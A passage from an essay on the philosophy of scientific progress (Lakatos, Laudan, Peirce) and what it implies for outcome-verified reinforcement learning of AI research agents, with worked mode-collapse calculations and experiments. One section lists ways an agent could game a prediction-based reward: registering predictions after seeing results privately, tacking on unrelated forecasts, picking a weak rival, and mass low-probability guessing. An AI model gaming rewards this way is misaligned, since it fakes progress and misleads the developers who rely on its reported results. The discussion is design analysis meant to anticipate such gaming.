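where n₁ and n₂ are whole numbers that label the lower and upper orbits, and R is a constant. Spectroscopists already knew the lines with n₁ = 2 and n₁ = 3. The formula implied further series, and Lakatos dates their discovery to 1914 (n₁ = 1), 1922 (n₁ = 4) and 1924 (n₁ = 5).

Bohr's theory also faced an apparent counterexample. In 1896 Edward Pickering had found lines in a star's light that resembled hydrogen's but fitted the formula only with half-integers, such as 2½, which the theory did not allow. Alfred Fowler later produced such lines in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Bohr replied that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies R by four. Since 4/n² equals 1/(n/2)², a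 helium line with an odd n looks like a hydrogen line with a half-integer. Bohr suggested looking for the lines in a tube of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen, and he turned out to be right.

Fowler accepted that the lines were helium's, but objected that their wavelengths still differed from Bohr's values. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact it and the electron both move round their common centre of gravity, and physicists allow for this by replacing the electron's mass m with the "reduced mass" m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. R is proportional to this mass. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so helium's constant divided by hydrogen's should be

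4 × (1 + 1/1,836) / (1 + 1/7,294) ≈ 4.0016,

and not exactly 4. For Fowler's line at 4,686 ångströms, the correction is a little under 2 ångströms. Modern measurements give the same ratio, and Fowler conceded in 1913.

Bohr had nothing to adjust because physicists knew both masses, so his correction could easily have come out wrong. Prout's followers, by contrast, had kept shrinking their unit until the weights fitted. Newton had also made the same correction for the Sun and a planet, and Bohr could have made his without hearing from Fowler.

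By the 1920s, supporters of Bohr's theory were making worse repairs to it. The theory gave a wrong formula for the light from two-atom molecules, so they replaced m² with m(m+1), where m is a whole number. The new formula fitted, but they had no reason for it, and Lakatos calls it "sadly ad hoc". Wave mechanics, which began with Louis de Broglie's work in 1924, soon replaced Bohr's programme, and it explains why m(m+1) was correct. Electron spin, which Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed in 1925, looked even less respectable, because the surface of their electron had to move faster than light. Ralph Kronig had thought of spin earlier but didn't publish it because he considered it inadmissible. Spin is now a basic part of physics, so a repair that is bad by Lakatos's standard can still be true.

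Lakatos tidied this history a good deal. He tells readers to take some of his statements about Bohr with "tons of salt". In the main text he writes that Bohr planned for spin from the outset, but he admits in a footnote that Bohr did not. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, traces Lakatos's bad reputation among historians to this habit of putting what really happened in the notes, though he finds Lakatos's views on the use of history quite reasonable. The tidying matters for a reward because we can show that a correction was planned only if the plan was written down at the time.

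In Bohr's case, then, a useful sign was visible within about a year, but it consisted of successful predictions, most of which an ordinary reward for results would have picked up. Lakatos's standard adds tolerance for his programme's conflict with Maxwell's theory.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Patel's examples for premise 2, Uranus and Mercury, are harder for Lakatos. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the spot. In 1859 he reported that the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) per century, and the modern figure is about 43. He again suggested unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Observers reported seeing the supposed planet, Vulcan, for about twenty years,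 but none of the sightings was confirmed.

By Lakatos's rules, the Neptune and Vulcan proposals were equally good at the outset. Both kept Newton's laws and predicted a body that nobody had seen. Both also followed the programme's plan for research, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* illustrates this heuristic with the search for a disturbing body. If anything, Vulcan had the better prospects, because the same method had just succeeded with Neptune. Someone judging by that record in 1859 would have been fairly confident that Vulcan existed. Lakatos's standard therefore does not refute premise 2 in this case.

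Later repairs were less natural. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. An exponent of 2 + δ makes the axis of an orbit turn by about 180° × δ on each circuit. Mercury makes about 415 circuits a century, so Hall could choose δ to give 43 arcseconds a century. The change would also slightly alter the Moon's motion, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's work on that motion had ruled it out.

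Einstein's general relativity gave the 43 arcseconds in 1915 without any adjustable parameters. Under Lakatos's original definition, it would have earned no credit for this, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. The philosopher Elie Zahar therefore proposed, and Lakatos accepted, that a known fact also counts as novel if the theory's author did not devise its core to explain that fact. This is sensible, but applying it requires knowing what the author was trying to do. Einstein was mainly concerned with other problems, but he had tested an earlier version of the theory on Mercury in 1913 and obtained only 18 arcseconds.

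### How long to wait

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, raised the main objection in the same 1970 volume: a programme that appears to be degenerating may be about to recover. Without a time limit, Lakatos's standard rules nothing out, because supporters can always ask for another year. With one, scientists may abandon a programme just before it recovers. Feyerabend asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Stopping at the limit is then much the same mistake as dropping a theory at its first failure.

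This danger arose in a live dispute over differences in average IQ scores between groups. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, used the method to compare a programme that looked for environmental causes with one that looked for hereditary causes. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating relative to the hereditary one. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reversal as at least a bit embarrassing for the method, although the method allows degenerating programmes to recover.

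Lakatos replied to Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, provided he does not deny its poor public record or deceive himself about the risk.

This is a reasonable answer for a scientist with a salary and spare time. It is much less useful to someone allocating money or computing time, who needs to know how much to give and when to stop. Lakatos did add that research foundations should refuse to fund such programmes and that journals should refuse their papers. But a date for ending funding is a time limit, so Feyerabend's objection applies fully. An AI agent is even more exposed than a human scientist because all its computing time comes out of somebody's budget, and permission to continue is no use to it without that time.

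The public record would still help a funder who had already decided to spend a tenth of the budget, for example, on long shots, because it would show which programmes were long shots, but it gives no reason for choosing that share. Alan Musgrave, who edited the 1970 volume with Lakatos, attempted an answer to Feyerabend in *Method or Madness?* (1976), but the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry he co-wrote describes the problem as still open. Part of the problem is that the record covers only past results. *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning* (Nyrup 2017) makes this criticism of Lakatos and argues that the decision to pursue a programme should depend on how much scientists can expect to learn from further work and what that work would cost.

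### Turning the criterion into a reward

Lakatos wrote that the scores of rival programmes "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times", but he gave no formula for them. A simple one would be

score = N − cH,

where N is the number of confirmed predictions that the rival did not make, H is the number of ad hoc repairs, c is the penalty for each repair, and the count covers the last W years. An agent would earn a reward when the programme it worked on outscored the rival.

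With c = 1, Bohr's programme scores 3 points for 1913 and 1914, one each for the helium lines in a tube without hydrogen, the corrected ratio and the first new hydrogen series. For its last years, roughly 1922 to 1925, Lakatos names at least two ad hoc repairs, the m(m+1) formula and a rule by Alfred Landé for certain double lines. But in those years spectroscopists also confirmed two more hydrogen series predicted by Bohr's 1913 formula. Counting only those two repairs, the score for this period is 0 if predictions count in the year they were confirmed, and −2 if they count in the year Bohr made them.

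We therefore need to record when each prediction was made and by whom. Lakatos credits the Copernicans with predicting the phases of Venus, and says that Brahe's followers explained them only afterwards. Yet the phases also follow from Brahe's system, which Brahe had published 22 years before Galileo saw them. Both systems get credit if we count everything a theory implies, but if we count only written forecasts, the credit depends on who happened to write one down. In 1590, neither system had a confirmed prediction that the other lacked, so the score could not have favoured Copernicus over Brahe under either rule.

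The formula also needs a test of whether a repair is ad hoc. A program could roughly check whether a repair predicts anything new by comparing the number of quantities it adjusts with the number of new measurements it forecasts. Nobody can tell whether all the new predictions fail until the results are in, so the Neptune hypothesis could not have been classified before the night the planet was discovered. Whether a repair is connected with the programme's plan is a matter of judgement. Lakatos compares such decisions to those of a jury, which applies general principles with common sense. A laboratory could make its agents file a plan beforehand and have a second model judge each repair against it, but the reward would then depend on how well that model judges.

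No window length suits every programme. Bohr's rose and declined within about twelve years, while the kinetic theory of heat needed decades to catch up. A five-year window would probably have cut off the kinetic theory before it caught up. In 1940, a thirty-year window would still have credited Bohr's programme with its early successes, long after physicists had moved to wave mechanics.

An agent trained to maximise this score could cheat in several ways. It could run an experiment privately and register the prediction once it knew the answer. Lakatos imagines a solitary Bohr who works through three flawed versions of his theory and publishes only the fourth, so that all the evidence seems to confirm it. Preventing this requires tests whose results the agent cannot see in advance. The agent could also attach unrelated predictions to its favourite core. For example, it could add a forecast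 that next year's models will be larger to a theory of how neural networks learn, and earn a point when they are. Philosophers call this the tacking paradox, and Lakatos admitted that he could exclude such additions only by appealing to something like simplicity. The agent would also pick a weak rival theory if it were allowed to choose its own.

The easiest trick is to make many unlikely guesses. An agent that registers 200 of them, each with a 5% chance of being right, can expect 10 confirmations without understanding anything. One remedy is to score the agent's probabilities against those from the rival programme. If the agent gives an event probability p and the rival gives it q, the agent receives log(p/q) if the event happens and log((1−p)/(1−q)) if it doesn't. Suppose the rival's 5% is accurate and the agent bluffs with 90%. Using natural logarithms, the agent gains about 2.9 in one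 case out of twenty and loses about 2.25 in the other nineteen, an average loss of about 2 per guess. But this reward only compares how well the two programmes predict new results, so it also penalizes a right theory that currently predicts less well.

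## Laudan on pursuing a theory before accepting it

Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a losing programme but gave them no way of deciding when they should. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists judge theories for two separate purposes, acceptance and pursuit, and that a theory can do well for one and badly for the other. Accepting a theory means treating it as the best supported one available. Pursuing it means working on it, for example by making it more precise, applying it to new cases or testing it.

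Nineteenth-century chemists often pursued a theory without accepting it. In *Theory Pursuit*, Whitt describes many who worked for years on John Dalton's atomic theory and used it in their research, but would not commit to its truth. Edward Frankland, a leading chemist of the time, did not want to be taken for a blind believer in it.

Belief and pursuit also follow different rules. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, points out that no one can rationally believe both general relativity and quantum mechanics as they stand, because they contradict each other, but a physicist can sensibly work on both. Someone can even work on an idea that is still too vague to be true or false. Consistency with established physics is therefore a much more reasonable test for acceptance than for pursuit, where it would have stopped Bohr in 1913.

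### Total and rate

Laudan applied his two standards to research traditions, which are families of theories much like Lakatos's research programmes. He thought science aims to solve problems. A tradition's total effectiveness is, roughly, the number and importance of the problems it has solved, minus the number and importance of the difficulties it has created, such as failed predictions and internal contradictions. Scientists should accept the tradition with the highest total, but should decide which to pursue by how fast each total has been growing. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan’s Theory of Scientific Rationality*, gives the rule for pursuit as a conditional: if a tradition has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals, it is rational to pursue it.

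Take two imaginary theories, and count every problem equally.

| | Problems solved | Difficulties | Total now | Total five years ago | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old theory | 120 | 20 | 100 | 95 | 1 a year |
| New theory | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 4 a year |

An engineer who needs an answer today should use the old theory, but a scientist choosing what to work on has good reason to choose the new one. If both rates hold, the gap of 80 shrinks by 3 a year, so the new theory catches up in about 27 years. Until then, rewarding the highest total would favour the old theory.

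The rates may not last. Laudan remarked that new traditions usually bring new techniques, which tend to solve a batch of problems quickly. A fast start may only mean that the easy problems were solved first.

### Problems with the rate

Whitt's *Indices of Theory Promise* (1992) denied that a high rate of progress is enough to make a theory worth pursuing. The main difficulty, which Nyrup also finds in Lakatos's account, is that the rate covers only past results. Past success can be evidence of future success, but then the theory's expected success is what matters, and scientists may have better evidence for that than the rate.

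Other critics have argued that a theory can deserve work without having a high rate of progress. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity. Physicists worked on it intensively for about a decade after 1915, but it then stagnated until the mid-1950s, when it returned as a major field. Judged by its rate in 1940, it was not worth pursuing. The philosopher Alexander Rueger made a similar criticism of Laudan in 1996. Laudan's defenders reply that he offered a high rate only as a sufficient condition for pursuit, so a low rate does not rule it out.

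This is a fair reading of Laudan, but it limits his rule to the one tradition in a field with the highest rate of progress. The rule then doesn't apply to the others, which include nearly all the doubtful cases.

The slow decades of general relativity also show that a theory's rate of solving problems depends on how many people work on it. Suppose 500 people solve 50 problems a year with one theory, while 5 people solve 2 a year with another. The first theory is 25 times as fast, but the second solves four times as many problems per person. Dividing the rate by effort would help, although with only five people a single lucky result changes the figure a lot. It would not help a theory that everyone has dropped. Nobody is solving problems with that theory, so its rate is zero, which then looks like a good reason for having dropped it.

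A theory too new to have a record needs a different kind of support. In 1976, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility (the new areas it has opened up and the anomalies it has dealt with) from its untested promise. When Copernicus started, he had only promise to go on and no finished system of his own to compare with Ptolemy's. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that Copernicus must have forecast that further revision was unlikely to make Ptolemy's astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

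After Copernicus published his theory in 1543, astronomers agreed about much of what was good and bad in it. Many liked that it did without the equant, and most thought its moving Earth was a serious problem because it contradicted Aristotle's physics. They differed mainly in what they did next. Astronomers at Wittenberg tried to transfer his methods to a system with a stationary Earth, while Galileo and others worked on a new physics that would allow the Earth to move. As Lichtenstein points out, a weakness in a promising theory can attract scientists because it gives them something definite to work on.

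### Later accounts of promise

Whitt's own two criteria concern a theory's future promise. The first is empirical fertility, roughly the theory's capacity to lead to new findings. The second is conceptual viability, or whether its basic ideas are sound enough to build on. A theory with no results can still do well on these criteria if it contains ideas that nobody has yet used.

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer instead look for potential coherence, that is, whether a young theory could grow into a well-connected body of knowledge that scientists might one day accept. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, which they wrote with Kosolosky, explains how this changes the way one reads a theory's failures. Gaps in what a theory explains matter when scientists decide whether to accept it, but the decision to pursue it depends more on whether it explains something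 its rivals cannot and comes with a plan for dealing with those gaps.

Duerr and Fischer object that a theory can be worth pursuing even if it has no prospect of being accepted. Physicists still study the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down. They know real magnets are not like this, but they learn from the model anyway.

Nyrup's standard, which weighs expected learning against the resources required, goes further by also counting what scientists would learn from a failure. It comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called it the economy of research. In the late 1980s, for example, physicists tested for a "fifth force" about 1% as strong as gravity, with a range of around 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they considered it refuted, but some continued the experiments because the equipment was already running and could still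 detect other small departures from Newton's law.

Work on the vortex atom produced the first serious tables of knots. Those tables count much more in its favour if promise means how much scientists will learn than if it means the chance of arriving at an acceptable theory of matter.

Duerr and Fischer also take up Peirce's idea, but they describe both the benefits of working on a theory and the effort it takes in terms of the theory's virtues. The benefits include accuracy, explanatory power and the ability to connect separate phenomena. A theory takes less effort to work on if it is simple, resembles something scientists already understand and comes with a plan for its development. An expert weighs these virtues and checks the weights against past theories that everyone admires. Duerr and Fischer do not think a formula could replace this judgement, and they expect competent experts to disagree.

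These criteria can also favour the wrong theory. Duerr and Fischer cite J. Brian Pitts, who argues that, given moderate weight on simplicity and on agreement with existing physics, a rival to general relativity was the better theory to pursue until the late 1910s. They offer this as evidence that their approach can challenge received opinion. It also shows that, in at least one famous case, someone reasonably judging which theory was more promising would have ranked Einstein's second. That would have done little harm if some physicists had still worked on general relativity.

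### Probability, value and cost

Peirce's idea has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a project succeeds, V the value of success and C the cost, in the same units. The project is worth pursuing if

p × V > C.

An idea with a 2% chance of a gain worth 1,000 units has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. It is worth pursuing if the effort required is equivalent to 10 units, but not if it is equivalent to 30. The idea is 98% likely to fail in both cases, so someone can rationally work on it while believing that it is false.

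Failure may also be worth something. If F is the value of finding out that the idea is wrong, the condition becomes

pV + (1 − p)F > C.

With F = 15, the expected value rises to 20 + 0.98 × 15 = 34.7, which does justify a cost of 30. Duerr and Fischer mention an extreme case, the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists argued beforehand that they would learn something important whether or not they found it.

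Nyrup's full model separates the probability that a hypothesis is true from the probability that the work will show whether it is. Scientists who are already certain that a hypothesis is true or false have nothing to learn by testing it. An unlikely hypothesis can be the best one to test first. Peirce recommended starting with those that promise "not to detain us long" unless they are true. Nyrup leaves cost out of the basic model because it is unclear whether money and knowledge can be measured in a common unit, and suggests treating the budget as a separate limit.

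Peirce's advice about quick tests is valuable because a quick test can make a project worth starting. Suppose the project that costs 30 can begin with a pilot study that costs 5, rules out 80% of wrong ideas and never rules out a right one. We spend the remaining 25 only if the idea survives the pilot, which has a probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.216. The expected cost falls to 5 + 0.216 × 25 = 10.4, against an expected gain of 20, so the project is now worth starting.

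Now suppose the pilot also fails a right idea half the time, because right ideas of this kind tend to predict badly at first. The expected gain drops to 10 while the expected cost is still about 10.15, so the project is no longer worth starting. A small early test makes long shots worth starting only if the right ones can pass it. A pilot based on careful weighing would have been useless for a theory like Prout's.

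The other weak point is p. If the project costs 10, it breaks even when p is 1%, and nobody can reliably tell whether a theory's p is 2% or 0.5%. Supporters can also justify almost any cost by claiming a large enough V.

String theory, for example, describes particles as vibrating strings and might unify all the known forces, but a direct test would need energies far beyond any existing accelerator. The physicist Lee Smolin accuses its supporters of believing more than the evidence supports, while the philosopher Richard Dawid argues that they have found legitimate ways to assess a theory without experiments. Cabrera thinks both sides confuse believing a theory with pursuing it. The lack of tests is a reason not to believe string theory, but the chance of unifying physics can still be a reason to work on it.

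That seems right, but it doesn't settle how many people should work on string theory. Smolin also complained that physicists were neglecting alternatives they could test. The expected-value rule applies to each additional researcher, and the hundredth will probably add much less than the first.

Šešelja and colleagues distinguish what is worth pursuing for one researcher from what is worth pursuing for a community. A geologist may think the field should keep working on a rival theory but lack the training for it, or have a career that depends on other work. The best set of projects may also leave out the best single project. With a budget of 30, two projects that each cost 15 and have an expected gain of 25 are better than one that costs 30 and has an expected gain of 40. Thomas Kuhn thought scientists had to disagree for a field to explore several theories. Šešelja and colleagues reply that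 scientists can all agree that several theories deserve work and then divide the work among themselves.

### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and many rocks and fossils on the two sides match. Most geologists explained the matching fossils by land bridges that had later sunk. Wegener could not name a force strong enough to move a continent, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the ones he suggested were far too weak. As direct evidence of movement, Wegener cited repeated measurements of Greenland's longitude, which he took to show that it was moving west by many metres a year. The true figure is about 2 centimetres, which nobody could then detect.

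A verifier in 1930 would have failed continental drift on its one precise prediction, even though its central claim was right. Many geologists went further and thought the theory wasn't worth pursuing. In a 2012 study, Šešelja and Erik Weber assessed that view using the idea of potential coherence and concluded that it was irrational. Geologists may still have been right not to accept the theory.

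Laudan's rule gives a less definite answer. In the 1920s Wegener was applying continental drift to fossils, mountain ranges and ancient climates, so the theory was arguably solving problems quickly. Believers in land bridges would have replied that the fossil problem was already solved. By the 1940s few people were working on drift, and its rate of solving problems was no longer a reason to pursue it.

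Potential coherence fits the case better, because drift connected several fields that had little to do with one another. The theory also later gained a plan for filling its main gap, the lack of a mechanism for moving the continents. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the crust, and that these could carry the continents. Holmes could not prove this, but it gave geophysicists something to investigate.

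The expected-value rule gives the clearest support for pursuing continental drift, because much of the work was cheap. In 1923 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America, with a grant from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, to compare its rocks with those at home. Even someone who gave drift a 2% chance of being right could have thought the trip worth the money. On Duerr and Fischer's account, the answer depends on how much weight each of a theory's strengths and weaknesses gets. Drift connected separate phenomena very well but agreed badly with the physics of the time, so two competent judges in 1925 could have reached opposite conclusions.

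Continental drift is an easy test for any account that favours pursuit, because we know the theory turned out to be right. A harder test is whether the account would also have favoured theories that failed. The vortex atom was simple, promised to unify physics and chemistry, and offered decades of well-defined mathematical work. In the 1950s the Australian geologist Samuel Warren Carey argued that the continents had separated because the whole Earth had expanded, which also explained the matching coastlines. Most of these accounts would have supported pursuing both theories. They help decide what deserves some work, but they don't identify the theory that will turn out to be right.

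It is also hard to say how much the neglect of continental drift slowed geology. The evidence that convinced most geologists in the 1960s came largely from the magnetism of rocks and from surveys of the ocean floor. As with isotopes, much of this work had other purposes. The US Navy paid for many of the surveys because of its interest in submarines.

### What the verifier's score decides

A geologist who refused to work on continental drift because the evidence was poor was using a standard for acceptance to decide what to pursue. Outcome-verified training does the same if the verifier measures how well an idea performs now. The score may be a good measure of which result to use today, but training also uses it to update the policy, and this changes which ideas the agent tries next.

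With a pass-or-fail verifier, RLVR raises only p and leaves out the V and C in the expected-value rule. Suppose one idea has a 2% chance of a gain worth 1,000, another has a 90% chance of a gain worth 1, and the verifier passes whichever succeeds. Their average rewards are 0.02 and 0.9, so the second gets 45 times as much reward. Their expected gains are 20 and 0.9, so if they cost the same, the first is about 22 times as valuable. A developer could correct this by making the reward proportional to the gain, but only if the gain arrives within the horizon.

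Premise 2 of Patel's argument, that no check available at the time picks out the true theory, is also a serious problem for deciding which theory to accept, but less so for deciding which to pursue. To pursue the true theory, a laboratory only needs to keep it among the ideas that get some work. It could do so even if premise 2 is true, provided it did not use the same score to decide both what to accept and what to pursue. In the example of the old and new theories, a verifier that scored the old one higher for 27 years would be right about acceptance every time, and the damage would come from training an agent to choose its work by those scores.

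## What outcome rewards do to lower-scoring ideas

Premise 3 of Patel's argument is that training on outcomes makes lower-scoring work rarer. A short calculation supports this, though the size of the effect depends heavily on how strong the training is. Experiments mostly agree with the calculation, but they measured the variety of a model's research ideas or of its correct solutions to a problem. None of them tracked a true theory that scored worse than a false one.

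### Two approaches that pass 60% and 40% of the time

Suppose an agent can choose between two approaches to a problem. Approach A passes the check 60% of the time and approach B passes 40% of the time. The agent starts out choosing each half the time. If p is its probability of choosing A, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p).

Policy-gradient training, the family of methods behind RLVR, adjusts a number called a logit for each option. The log-odds of choosing A, log(p/(1 − p)), are the difference between the two logits. In the simplest version, each logit changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage, which is its pass rate minus the current average. A's advantage is 0.2(1 − p) and B's is −0.2p, so the log-odds change at the rate

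p × 0.2(1 − p) − (1 − p) × (−0.2p) = 2p(1 − p) × 0.2.

The final 0.2 is the gap between the pass rates, and doubling it would double the speed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves the general rule for any number of outcomes, assuming idealised training with no sampling noise.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as A's share approaches 100%, which slows the change. In arbitrary units of training time, A takes about 33 units to go from 50% to 90% of attempts and about 240 more to reach 99%. Some methods correct for this factor, so the log-odds grow by 0.2 per unit and A goes from 50% to 99% in 23 units. In both cases, B's share keeps falling towards zero but never reaches it.

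An approach can also fall behind an equally good one just because the agent tries it less often. Suppose two approaches always pass, the agent tries them 30% and 10% of the time, and all its other attempts fail. The average reward is 0.4, so both approaches have an advantage of 0.6. But the common one's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the rare one's at only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Sinha and colleagues saw this on a grid with two equally good destinations, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. The agent found both early in training, but ended up going to the first nearly every time. A new research idea is at a similar disadvantage, because a model that learned from existing papers will seldom propose it.

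### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy π has moved from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, a small change in the probability of any option brings no further gain. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives step by step, this gives log π = log π₀ + reward/β + a constant. The constant is the same for both options, so it cancels when we compare them:

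new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β).

For a gap of 0.2, the result depends on β and on how often the agent tried B at the start.

| β | Odds of A over B multiply by | B's final share, starting from 50% | B's final share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 45% | 0.82% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 27% | 0.37% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 1.8% | 0.018% |

B never disappears completely, but a share of 0.018% is about one attempt in 5,400. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that, for two common kinds of penalty, nearly all attempts go to one strategy when the gap is large enough relative to β. In this example, if A and B start with equal shares, A gets 99% of attempts once the gap is 4.6 times β.

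The formula assumes that the agent can choose an approach but can't influence whether it passes. If the agent can also learn which attempts at B will pass, it can keep those and drop the others. Applied to single attempts, the formula raises the odds of every passing attempt by the same factor, whichever approach it uses. When β is small, almost only passing attempts remain, and 40% of them use B. Training therefore reduces an idea's share most when the idea lags for reasons the researcher can't fix. A programmer whose unusual method fails because of careless slips may be able to learn to avoid them, but no amount of skill would have let a Copernican in 1590 see the stars' parallax.

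Training may not reach even the 60 to 40 result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a neural network may be unable to reproduce the starting model's exact mix of passing answers. If it can't, training with a small β favours any policy that passes slightly more often, including one that repeats a single passing answer.

### An approach that improves with work

The example has so far kept both pass rates fixed, but the reason to keep a lagging theory is that it may improve. Suppose A always passes 60% of the time, while B starts at 40% and gains 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, up to a ceiling of 80%. B improves because the agent saves its code and results, so later attempts build on earlier ones. B's pass rate matches A's after 200 attempts. An agent that worked only on B would have about 240 passes after 400 attempts, the same as if it had worked only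 on A. After 1,000 attempts, it would have about 720 passes with B, compared with 600 with A.

Training may stop sampling B before then. Let the agent make 10 attempts a round, and let training raise the log-odds of A after each round by s times the current gap, where s is the strength of the training. If x is the number of times the agent has tried B, the gap is 0.2 − 0.001x, and B gets 10(1 − p) new attempts each round. Starting from p = 0.5 and adding up the small changes gives

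log(2p) = (s/10) × (0.2x − 0.0005x²).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, 2s, at x = 200, where B catches up. The left-hand side can't exceed log 2, about 0.69, because p can't exceed 1. So if s is above about 0.35, B never gets its 200 attempts.

With s = 0.5, B's share of attempts is only one in six after 20 rounds. B gets little more than 90 attempts in total, however long training lasts, and its pass rate stalls at 49%. With s = 0.2, B's share falls to about a quarter and then recovers, and B eventually replaces A. The two settings look similar at the start, when s = 0.5 raises the odds of A by about 10% per round and s = 0.2 raises them by about 4%.

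Weaker optimisation or a large enough penalty for moving away from the starting model would therefore keep B from being abandoned. With β = 0.2, B keeps at least 27% of the attempts and catches up within about 740 total attempts, but with β = 0.05 catching up could take about 11,000.

A longer horizon also works. If the agent must choose one approach for a whole project and its reward is the total number of passes, B wins in any project longer than about 400 attempts. If the reward depends only on the pass rate at the end, 200 attempts are enough. After 400, B leads by 0.2 in pass rate, so training strengthens B instead. The drawback is that the agent gets one reward for every 400 attempts instead of one for each attempt.

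Mathematicians study choices like this as bandit problems, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) separates two kinds of improvement. If every option improves with time, regardless of who works on it, the best rule is to choose the option with the highest current reward. If an option improves only when someone works on it, the best plan is to stay with a single option for the whole period. The discovery of isotopes and the surveys of the ocean floor were improvements of the first kind, since they came from other research. But the rule for that case assumes the chooser knows every option's current reward, and an agent that has stopped trying B would not notice that B had improved.

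*Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023) proves that when improvement depends on work, a chooser who knows every current reward and always takes the highest can fall further behind at every step. A patient chooser can't tell in advance which options will keep improving. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) shows this with pairs of cases. In both cases, one option gives a constant reward and the other's reward rises at first, but the rising reward then stalls in one case and keeps rising in the other. No rule can tell the cases apart before that point because they look identical until then. This is a mathematical version of premise 2, and it means that an agent that stays with every lagging approach will waste a lot of work on the ones that stall.

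Taking the best current option can even be the better policy over a short horizon, because trying alternatives reduces reward from the first day. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) finds that requiring more evidence before abandoning an option makes an agent less likely to settle on the wrong one too early. In the example, this means lowering s.

### Training a model on the results of its ideas

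In the experiment closest to this calculation, Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to generate ideas, using benchmark scores as the reward. The model proposed 128 ideas a round for the first task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and 256 for the second, improving a method for teaching a model mathematics. An idea got a reward of 0 if its code failed to run.

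The average reward on the first task rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. On the second, where the reward was the accuracy of the resulting model, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. The best idea in each round went up and down but showed no clear improvement. The original mathematics program, with no changes at all, scored 0.480, so even after training the average proposal was worse than doing nothing. (The average counts failed runs as zero, and some of the gain probably came from fewer failures.)

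In the first round of the language-model task, 51 of the 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas: swapping a standard component of the network for a similar one, or averaging the network's weights over several points in its training. By the last round, 119 of the 128 did, a roughly twentyfold increase in the odds.

The lost ideas were not necessarily worse. The model wrote out its reasoning before each proposal, and the proposals with the longest reasoning were the least likely to run. Si and colleagues suspect that these were the more complex ideas, and the model learned to reason more briefly. They also report that the coding model could not implement many of the promising ideas. These ideas scored zero, as bad ones did, just as a theory can fail a check when the tools for testing it are immature.

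Every proposal also started from the same baseline program, so no idea could improve with work the way B did. The researchers tried showing the model its earlier results and rewarding longer reasoning or more varied ideas. They stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.

Evolutionary search, which builds variants of successful ideas and leaves the model unchanged, did improve the best result. In ten rounds, it cut the time to train the small language model to a fixed standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. It also beat sampling the same number of ideas independently. But the search used GPT-5 and two versions of Claude, all more capable than Qwen3-30B, so we can't credit the whole difference to the method. Of the three models, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

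### Losing the route or losing the ability

A research task has no complete list of good ideas, so nobody can say exactly what Qwen3-30B stopped proposing. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a finite number of solutions. The player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). A program listed every solution to 150 puzzles. The researchers then had a small model attempt each puzzle 320 times and measured its coverage, the share of the solutions it found.

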